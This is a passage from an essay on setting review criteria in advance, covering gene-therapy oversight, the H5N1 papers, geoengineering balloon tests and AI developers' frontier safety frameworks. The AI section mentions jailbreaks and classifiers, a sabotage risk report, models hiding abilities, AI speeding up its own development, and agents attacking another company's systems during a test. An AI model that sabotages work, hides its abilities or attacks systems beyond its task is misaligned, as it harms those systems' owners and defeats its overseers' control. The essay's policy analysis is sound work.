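The group filled the gap with a document called "Points to Consider". Its members discussed a 13-page draft at their first meeting in October 1984, and NIH published a revised draft for comment in January 1985. It received only 15 comments, most on minor technical matters. The RAC approved the text in May. According to a US Department of Energy Human Genome Program summary of a later talk by Walters, the document contained 110 questions for researchers. The questions covered possible benefits and harms, alternatives,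 fair selection of patients and protection of their privacy.

Some of the questions were very specific. Researchers planned to carry the new gene into a patient's cells with a retrovirus, a type of virus that inserts its genes into those of the cell. Because it inserts them more or less at random, it might switch on a gene that causes cancer. It might also combine with other viruses and spread to other people. The group therefore asked whether researchers had tried a similar procedure in non-human primates, and with what results. The final version asked about "non-human primates and/or other animals". Areen describes this wording as more neutral, since primate studies could delay human trials for years.

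Each question implied a criterion. A risk of infecting the patient's family, for example, counted against a trial. But the group set hardly any thresholds. It did not specify how many animals a researcher must treat or how small the risk of cancer must be.

Three members drafted the one firm limit during a lunch break on 1 April 1985. It covered changes to eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them, which a patient's children would inherit. The final wording was that the RAC would "not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations". It would consider only changes to the body's other cells. Walters and colleagues explain that the members wanted to protect ordinary gene therapy at a time when religious leaders were campaigning against inherited changes. The refusal stayed in the document until 2019. Like the British limit on embryo research, it was easy to accept at first because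 nobody was ready to do what it ruled out.

Critics disagreed about who should be in the group. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted more scientists and doctors because it thought most of the critical decisions would be scientific. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his foundation wanted theologians, anthropologists and economists. Membership mattered because the group had decided which questions were relevant, and NIH had chosen its members without consulting the public.

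#### Reviewing one trial at a time

A researcher needed approval from the hospital's ethics board, its biosafety committee and the RAC, and in practice from the working group too. The first successful application came from Steven Rosenberg and his colleagues at the National Cancer Institute. They wanted to put a marker gene into immune cells to track them after returning them to cancer patients. The experiment was controversial even though it was not a treatment. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) records that the investigators were reluctant to give the RAC the safety information it requested. Rosenberg (2021), in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, recalls that the reviewers were split at first and that the director of NIH wanted a unanimous decision. A later vote was 13 to 0, with one abstention. So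 the reviewers had agreed for three years on what to ask, but still disagreed about how good the answers had to be.

The first approved treatment followed in 1990. The patient was Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old who had almost no defence against infection because her body lacked an enzyme. She grew up healthy, but she also kept taking a synthetic version of the enzyme, so it is hard to tell how much the new gene helped.

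The reviews that followed assessed each proposal individually, as European law requires for modified crops. At a meeting in 1991, for instance, a reviewer objected to a proposal for treating ovarian cancer. According to the RAC minutes, he said the mouse experiments did not meet the requirement in "Points to Consider" for the most appropriate animal model, because the researchers had used loose tumour cells rather than solid tumours. He wanted them to do the experiment with solid tumours before the committee approved the trial.

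The questions also suited diseases their writers had not considered. The group had expected to review treatments for rare inherited disorders caused by a single gene, but of the 200 treatment proposals formally reviewed by February 1998, only 33 concerned such disorders and 138 concerned cancer. Walters still thought the original questions would make a good checklist. A numerical limit on risk set for children with a fatal immune disorder would probably have been less useful for adults with skin cancer.

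Asking the right questions did not prevent every disaster. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs, died in a trial that the RAC had discussed in public. Federal inspectors concluded that the researchers had broken the trial's conditions by treating him although his blood tests should have excluded him, and by not promptly reporting serious side effects in earlier volunteers. A French trial shows the limits of setting questions in advance more clearly. By early 2003, two children in that trial had developed leukaemia after a retrovirus inserted the new gene beside one that can cause cancer. The working group had known about this danger in 1985, but nobody could measure it until doctors had treated some children.

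#### Winding the reviews down

Officials reduced the RAC's role in stages. Under an agreement that took full effect in 1997, the FDA alone approved trials and the RAC became an advisory forum. Its members still discussed novel trials in public, but selected fewer as the methods became familiar. The Institute of Medicine found that the RAC publicly discussed as few as 20% of proposals, and recommended that it do so only in exceptional cases.

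In 2016 NIH adopted criteria for choosing which gene therapy proposals its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) would review. The criteria were an unknown risk, safety data from an animal model of unknown value, or a delivery method whose toxic effects doctors knew little about. The RAC then reviewed only three of the next 275 proposals, according to RAPS (2018), an association of regulatory professionals. The heads of NIH and the FDA argued that the risks of gene therapy were no longer unique or unpredictable enough to justify special oversight, as BioNews' *Special rules for US gene therapy trials relaxed* reported. In April 2019 NIH stopped accepting proposals for review and gave the committee a new name and a wider brief to study emerging technologies (NIH, 2019). The renamed committee met for the last time in September 2025.

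In *Sunset on the RAC*, Kahn and Mastroianni asked when special oversight of a new technology should end. A later version of NIH's *Points to Consider in the Design and Submission of Protocols* committed the RAC to revising the questions as it gained experience, but included no test for when the committee should stop reviewing trials.

When the reviews ended, the refusal to consider inherited changes no longer had any effect. By then Congress had imposed a stricter rule, which since 2016 has barred the FDA from considering any trial that would make inherited changes to an embryo. The three members who met over lunch in 1985 had never heard of mitochondrial replacement, which uses part of a donor's egg to spare a child a serious disease. Walters and colleagues point out that Congress's rule blocks this too.

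### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had paid for both studies. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them.

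In 2007 the board had published a definition of research that others could directly misuse to threaten public health, and a list of questions for weighing the risks and benefits of publishing such research. But it had not settled how large a risk would justify withholding a result, or who would be allowed to see a withheld result.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out key details. It feared that someone could use the data to create and release a dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing* reports that selected scientists would still have received the full information. The advice had no legal force, but NIH accepted it and both journals held the papers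 back.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider the revised papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further revision. The members who voted in favour thought the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to endanger the public. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that countries would cooperate against a pandemic only if scientists shared what they knew.

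Some of the facts had changed between the two meetings. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air. According to NIH, the board members had also seen unpublished data on the spread of the disease and heard from security officials. The government had found no workable way to give the details only to selected scientists, so the board now had to choose between full publication and none.

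It is hard to tell which of these changes persuaded the members who switched. The board could have agreed in advance to withhold a method only if a competent laboratory could use it to make a deadly virus that spreads between people. An outsider could then have checked whether the new facts about the ferrets put the paper below that threshold. As it was, members could have changed their minds about the evidence or about the value of secrecy. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained to officials that they had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they wanted. He may have been wrong, but the board had no stated threshold to cite in reply.

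Even without agreed criteria, the board had a good case for advising in December that the details be withheld. It could reverse that advice later, as it did in March, but it could not undo publication. Withholding the details caused a delay of several months in work that might have helped with surveillance. The health secretary accepted the new advice in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

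#### The criteria that came later

On the first day of the March meeting, officials published a general policy on research that could be misused. Under it, federal agencies were to review the projects they were funding that involved both at least one of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins and at least one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a microbe easier to transmit. The government had moved the main review from when a scientist submits a paper to an earlier stage, when the work is being funded.

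In February 2013 the US health department went further and adopted seven criteria for funding any project likely to produce an H5N1 virus that spreads through the air between mammals. A project had to meet all of them:

- The new virus could also arise through natural evolution.
- The research addresses a question of great importance to public health.
- No safer method could answer the question.
- The laboratory can sufficiently control the risk of an accident.
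- It can also sufficiently control the risk of deliberate misuse.
- The researchers expect to share the results widely.
- The type of funding allows officials to oversee the work.

The criterion on sharing results directly addresses the problem of 2011. If reviewers expect somebody will want to keep a result secret, they can refuse to fund the experiment. The criteria on accidents and misuse leave more to judgement, because reviewers must decide what "sufficiently" means.

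In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework with eight criteria for work on any enhanced microbe likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The department dropped the requirement that the virus could arise naturally, and asked instead whether the microbe was a credible source of a future pandemic. It also required the work to be ethically justifiable. The criteria were public, but the department kept the reviewers' names and reasoning confidential, so outsiders could not see how the reviewers applied the criteria to the handful of projects they considered.

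The White House had issued a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order lists seven outcomes, such as increasing a microbe's ability to spread, but covers only research that could have "significant societal consequences". Officials had to interpret that phrase before they knew which grants to stop. That summer NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The deadline for the new policy passed in September, and at the start of 2026 the suspension was still in force, with no published test for ending it.

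After more than a decade of writing criteria, the US government was again stopping work before deciding how to judge it. It had learned a good deal about which questions to ask, but an administration that distrusted the earlier reviewers had little reason to accept their conclusions.

### Five criteria for a balloon

The climate experiments under review posed almost no physical danger. Some scientists think people could cool the Earth by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect sunlight as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. A British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned to test part of the equipment by flying a tethered balloon one kilometre up and pumping a small amount of water to it through a hose.

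The public research councils that were paying for SPICE made the test depend on a stage gate, which means that the team could not go on to the next stage until a panel had reviewed its plans. The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from a civil society group and two social scientists, according to slides published by the National Academies. It met in June 2011 and applied five criteria that the councils had set:

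1. The test is safe, and the team has identified the main risks and can manage them.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly enough for a balanced public debate.
4. The team has described the future uses and effects of the technology, and has arranged to review them as new information appears.
5. The team has found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups think of those uses and effects.

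The panel was satisfied on safety and regulation, but wanted more work on the other three criteria. In September the councils postponed the flight for six months to give the team time to do this work. Meanwhile, more than 50 campaigning organisations had signed an open letter demanding that the project stop. They objected less to the water than to the shift the test represented, from cutting emissions to hiding their effects.

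The first two criteria were easier to apply because engineers and aviation authorities already had tests for them, but the panel had no comparable test for the others. A team can always hold another public meeting or consider another possible use of its technology, and the councils had not specified how much would be enough. In public workshops held around that time, nearly all participants would have let the balloon fly, although very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. A panel could reasonably have read that as support for the flight or as a reason to stop before it led to something people did not want.

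In May 2012 the project's leader announced that the team had cancelled the flight. He gave two main reasons. Geoengineering research had no agreed rules, and a patent application involving somebody on the project created a possible conflict of interest. The councils had taken more care than most funders to state their criteria beforehand, but none of the five criteria mentioned patents or conflicts of interest. The sociologist Jack Stilgoe, who spent three years studying the project for his book *Experiment Earth*, looks at how experiments like this become controversial. This one did so partly because engineers saw it as a hose and some water, while campaigners saw it as the first step towards controlling the climate.

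### A committee that wrote its own framework

Scientists on Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, planned to send a balloon up about 20 kilometres, release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust, probably chalk, and measure how it behaved. An airliner releases more particles on an ordinary flight, so the dust itself would have had no noticeable effect on the climate.

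No public funder had set criteria for SCoPEx. Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019, when the scientists had been planning the experiment for several years, and left it to work out how to judge the project. The members agreed on a framework by consensus, according to the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024). It had four parts, which a member describes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*:

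- a financial review;
- a review of the scientific and technical merit;
- a legal review;
- engagement with society.

The committee then had to advise Harvard on the basis of these reviews. It could not stop the experiment itself.

The scientists wanted to begin with a test flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in the summer of 2021. They would release no dust and only check that the balloon and its instruments worked. On 24 February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee. Their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (Saami Council, 2021), rejected the flight because it was part of developing a technology they opposed. At the end of March the committee recommended that Harvard suspend the flight until people in Sweden had been consulted. The Swedish Space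 Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, had also pulled out.

The committee was writing its framework while it judged the project, which advocates of prior criteria warn against. Yet the members do not seem to have bent the framework to suit a verdict. They had published a draft of their plans for public engagement in 2020, before the letter arrived, and they had no obvious reason to want the project to fail. But they were short of time. The member who wrote for Legal Planet concluded that oversight has to begin when the research does, because the committee struggled to catch up with a project that had been under way for years. If the committee had started earlier, the scientists might have consulted the Saami before choosing a launch site.

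Harvard accepted the recommendation, and the flight never happened. In late 2023 the scientists told the committee they intended to suspend the whole project, and the committee disbanded on 18 March 2024. UC Santa Cruz, the university of one of the committee's co-chairs, said the committee's final report, which sets out the framework, may be the project's most lasting legacy.

People on both sides have treated SCoPEx as proof that such oversight cannot work for small experiments. Talati, the other co-chair, completely disagrees. She says some people have told her that existing rules for climate research are good enough, and others that nobody can govern this research well, so it should not go ahead. One cancelled project is weak support for either view, since the committee never got to review a release of dust.

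Others have since written more general criteria. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) welcomes a framework that sets out principles of justice and calls for ethicists to take part in the research. In May 2026, nearly 15 years after the SPICE panel met, Britain's environmental science research council, NERC (2026), reported that it was still working with the government and others to develop a framework for research on reflecting sunlight.

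Strict oversight may also reward researchers who avoid attention. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that opponents have forced the cancellation of some highly visible experiments while similar work has gone ahead in less visible settings. The SPICE and SCoPEx teams sought permission to release water and chalk, but released nothing. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking any committee.

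### What four cases can show

| | What reviewers had agreed | Who agreed it | First decision | Did it hold? | What people wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | 110 questions and a refusal to consider inherited changes | The RAC and its working group | Approve a marker study (1988) | Yes | Revised questions and FDA guidance |
| Flu papers | A definition and some questions, but no threshold | The board itself | Withhold key details (2011) | No, the board reversed it in three months | Criteria for funding (2013 and 2017) |
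| SPICE | Five criteria | The research councils | Postpone the flight (2011) | The team cancelled the flight | A British framework, unfinished in May 2026 |
| SCoPEx | Nothing at first, then a four-part framework | The advisory committee | Suspend the test flight (2021) | Yes, and the project later ended | The committee's final report (2024) |

Gene therapy shows that useful criteria for a technology can be written before its first trial. The flu board twice reached a decision without a threshold, so a review body can act without one. SPICE shows that criteria set in advance can miss something that turns out to matter.

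The cases can't show how often any of this happens, or whether prior criteria lead to better decisions. In gene therapy, the questions came first and the reviews lasted for decades, while the board reversed itself on the flu papers within months, but the two bodies also differed in many other ways. Gene therapy put a few very sick patients at risk, and they or their parents wanted the treatment, whereas an altered flu virus could endanger people all over the world who had never agreed to the risk. The RAC could also learn from one trial before it approved the next, while the board had only two papers, each of which could be published only once.

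The review bodies also had different powers. Researchers who ignored the RAC could lose their NIH money, but most private companies submitted their plans voluntarily. The flu board could only advise, although the journals did as it asked. The SPICE panel reported to the people paying for the balloon. The SCoPEx committee advised a university, and a launch company in another country could stop the flight without the committee's help. People may comply with a review body's decision because its criteria were good or because they could not defy it.

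Publicity reinforced the effect of criteria in some of these cases and worked against it in others. Anyone could attend an RAC meeting and read its list of approved trials, and Walters thought this openness was important in getting the public to accept gene therapy. The flu board heard some of its evidence in secret. SPICE had clearer criteria at the start than SCoPEx did, but both faced organised opposition and neither balloon flew. The opposition might have stopped them whatever the reviewers had agreed.

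These cases are also famous, usually because something went wrong or people quarrelled, so they leave out committees that quietly approved a dull experiment. Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022) took a wider sample of climate experiments, screening 44 and comparing 21 to find out who defends and opposes them, and why. Even a sample of that size would not show what the same reviewers would have decided under the other approach. For example, nobody had a second board review the flu research in December 2011 using a threshold set in advance, or a second panel review the SPICE balloon without the five criteria.

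## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

Unlike the biologists and climate scientists, who had to persuade reviewers from outside their own laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly review them in-house, by criteria they wrote themselves. The industry calls these frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They are harder to review than a drug because they have no single purpose. The same model may repair a website, plan a holiday and explain how a virus enters a cell, so reviewers have to consider what people might do with it and, more recently, what it might do on its own.

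Most large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. The first dates from September 2023, so there are now three years of evidence on what happens when a company writes its criteria before it has the model.

### From a test score to a decision

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that is very good at biology. Its staff first test what the model can do by asking it questions that working virologists find hard and having it plan experiments. They also test a version that has not been trained to refuse, because a determined user may get around the refusals. A low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one.

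The staff then compare the results with the thresholds in the framework. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. If the model has reached the threshold, or the staff can't tell whether it has, the developer adds safeguards. A second program, called a classifier, may read the questions and answers and block dangerous ones. The developer may offer some functions only to customers it has vetted. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Then it pays people to look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards.

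An internal group reads all this and advises the executives, who make the decision. Directors oversee the executives. The companies differ mainly in who can stop the executives.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes a recommendation. Under the company's framework of April 2025, its leaders may accept or reject it, and the board may reverse their decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, a power OpenAI confirmed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and owns a large share of it. The committee might not examine every model, since *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

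At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a report on a model's risks and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether to release the model. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after making the decision. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors. Directors who disliked the decision could replace the chief executive.

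Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left release decisions to internal councils, including one on the safety of very capable systems. Meta's framework, from the same month, left them to senior executives, who were to withhold any model rated "high" risk and stop developing any model rated "critical" risk. Neither company named an outsider who could overrule these decisions.

Before OpenAI had a framework for these decisions, it ran a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor. The board had to approve models as powerful as GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. In late 2022, before the board had approved it, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft denied this when the New York Times asked in 2024, then confirmed it. Better criteria would not have helped the board in this case, because a team at Microsoft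 ran the test without asking it.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. The company has published every revision with a list of changes, so outsiders can see what happened to thresholds it had set beforehand. The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do a specified dangerous thing, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place before going further. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, similar to those laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes. The models of the time belonged at level 2, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need level 3. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left level 4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what such models would require.

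Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) backed the levels with a promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. To meet the standard for level 3, engineers developed more accurate classifiers, and Anthropic put the level into force in May 2025.

Locating the thresholds was much harder. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave the example of biology, where its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because someone who can get good answers about viruses may still fail at the laboratory work. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but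 the results were ambiguous too. By the time such a trial ends, the company also has more powerful models than the one it tested.

A regulator can check a limit on liver injuries from a stroke drug by counting the injuries, and the drug stays the same throughout a five-year trial. Anthropic's threshold, however, concerns an event that nobody is allowed to stage, so its staff have to use tests of something else to infer whether a model has reached it. Those tests were informative while models failed them, but once models passed, they could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that was only knowledgeable.

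Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for models that could do AI research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It wrote a report on the danger of sabotage by the model anyway, in case it had. This was a sensible way to treat doubt, and the company did the same in biology by adding safeguards before it was sure they were necessary. But it also noted that a company that cannot say whether its model has reached a threshold has a weak case for asking governments or rivals to act.

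### Revising a threshold with the model in view

Anthropic changed many of its criteria as models approached them. Under its 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint" for further study, because it had concluded that these abilities, to the degree it first considered, would not require level 3 safeguards. It also stopped using tests fixed in advance, and removed a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and a threshold because nobody knew how to measure such a margin. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built a model at the level below.

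In the most awkward change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for level 3 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, just as it was about to apply that level for the first time. Anthropic argued that the danger level 3 addressed came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees who could steal the weights would hardly add to it. The argument is respectable, but a critic could still suspect that Anthropic adjusted the standard to suit the case, because students in Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's experiments also gave respectable arguments when they adjusted the requirements for a police chief after learning who the candidates were.

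Other revisions look more like those made by the software developers Shreya Shankar studied, who learned from the outputs they were grading. For example, readers of version 3 could not tell whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant twice as much progress or researchers twice as productive. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant twice as much progress. Some changes also gave outsiders more power. Since April the Trust has been able to ask for an external review.

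The company came to prefer looser wording because of a 2024 review in which its staff found small lapses in following the policy. They had finished one round of tests three days late, and in others had not used some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses had not made its models noticeably less safe, and concluded, among other things, that the policy needed more flexibility. That may be reasonable for a three-day delay, but a fixed deadline is useful partly because anyone can see when the company misses it.

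### What version 3 put in their place

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It keeps a list of capability thresholds, but most of them no longer require the company to reach a fixed level of safety before it continues. The list has two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and one for what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says of the recommendations in the second column that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

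The company's reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop, the careless ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. The company also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND reported that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

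Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgement on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with dates, which it describes as public targets and not as hard commitments. A few promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
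- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one has weak safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the revised pledge means Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released one as good. Anthropic has since added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

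In that most likely case, the company may rely on "marginal risk", the danger its own model adds to what others already pose. Suppose three companies each sell a model that would help an attacker, and the chance of an attack is 3% a year as long as anyone sells one. Each company can correctly argue that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, yet if all three keep selling, the 3% risk remains. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the policy partly addresses this by requiring the board and the Trust themselves to approve a decision that depends on such reasoning.

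### The line at double speed

The most demanding of the new thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer whose models help to build their successors may lose control of the pace. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled for reasons that probably include automation. In Anthropic's example, a year's progress normally makes a model equivalent to one trained with nine times the resources. At double speed, the figure would be 81 times, because two ordinary years of progress would multiply it by nine twice. The company revised this definition in July, for the second time in four months, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

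In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining internal data. Scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That interval includes the threshold of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

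People with the same document and much the same evidence disagreed about whether the models had crossed its threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it in July. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' findings that it looked as if they had (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The chairs of American review boards disagreed in the same way about whether a skin test was a minimal risk, but they had only a short description to go on, whereas METR had weeks of access and a numerical threshold.

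On 10 November, Anthropic decided the matter itself, stating in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall direction. Using a forecast makes sense for a danger that may be visible only after the event, but it also makes the judgement hard to check, because Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts from what METR could publish.

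The consequences are less clear. Anthropic had planned to record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company by this stage, and to attempt unusually ambitious security research. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold and leaves out important information. It has to stop only if it has clear evidence that competitors are well behind. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". By 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was considering a further revision to keep people in control of development.

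Even so, the threshold was useful. METR had a specific claim to investigate because Anthropic had written down a number, and investors learned that the company thought it had reached a point it had once said would call for much greater care.

### Promises and plans

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, was one of the main advocates of the new version. He had also been a leading advocate of if-then commitments, and argued for them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers goals to aspire to. If a company made a promise before it knew what the world would look like, keeping it blindly might make people less safe, for example by letting a reckless competitor take the lead. Supporters add that the new policy gives outsiders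 more information, since the company has to publish its view of the risks and of what the whole industry would need to do about them.

Mowshowitz replies that the company has broken old promises that people relied on when they made important decisions. In a second post under the same title, he argues that trust is the central principle of a policy built on flexibility and "strong argument", which the company can rewrite at any time. He advises readers to treat the policy as a plan of action. His post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a longer list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, one of which is the loss of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered with his own list of decisions that had cost the company money, including a delay to one of its models.

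Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes acts against its commercial interest. Brad Hooker's objection that it is hard to trust people whose behaviour one can't predict still applies, because most of the people a frontier model could harm have never met anyone at the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is probably sincere, but it depends entirely on what the people who made it believe.

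The critics seem right that the change made Anthropic less accountable. Under the old policy, anyone could have noticed if the company had released a model without the required safeguards. Now a critic has to show that the company's argument is weak, often without seeing the redacted evidence. But the old promise had already lost some of its force, because it depended on a threshold nobody could locate, so nobody could see whether the company had broken it. The company could also amend the old policy, and did so three times before replacing it with version 3.

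Some parts of version 3 remain easy to check, such as whether a Risk Report is on time. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its "bug bounty" participants, outsiders it pays for each jailbreak they find. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that staff built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Setting the comparison beforehand made it harder for the company to count just any improvement as success, though it still judged the result itself.

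### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it begins with criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. Under the version of April 2025, a danger had to be:

- plausible, so that somebody can trace a path from the capability to the harm;
- measurable, so that tests can follow the capability as it grows;
- severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
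- new, in that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021;
- immediate or impossible to put right.

Three kinds of capability met OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Because the second criterion is that a danger must be measurable, a danger that nobody knows how to measure gets no threshold, although ignorance is a reason to worry more. OpenAI kept a separate list of dangers to study, including models that hide their abilities, but being on that list does not by itself block a release.

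OpenAI's framework set two thresholds for each tracked capability. A model was High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI had to have safeguards ready before it released a High model, and during development for a Critical one. But it had not worked out what the safeguards for a Critical model should be, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had specified some.

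That case arose in 2026, when OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this for some weeks. It described stronger safeguards along with the rating, and began to release the model two days later. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had started to rewrite the framework in August, after its agents attacked another company's systems during a test in July.

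OpenAI set the threshold in advance but wrote the safeguards when the model was already awaiting release. The earlier wording still mattered because it established when the company should stop and think. But it did not define which safeguards would be good enough, and the people who decided that knew which model they were judging and how much it was worth.

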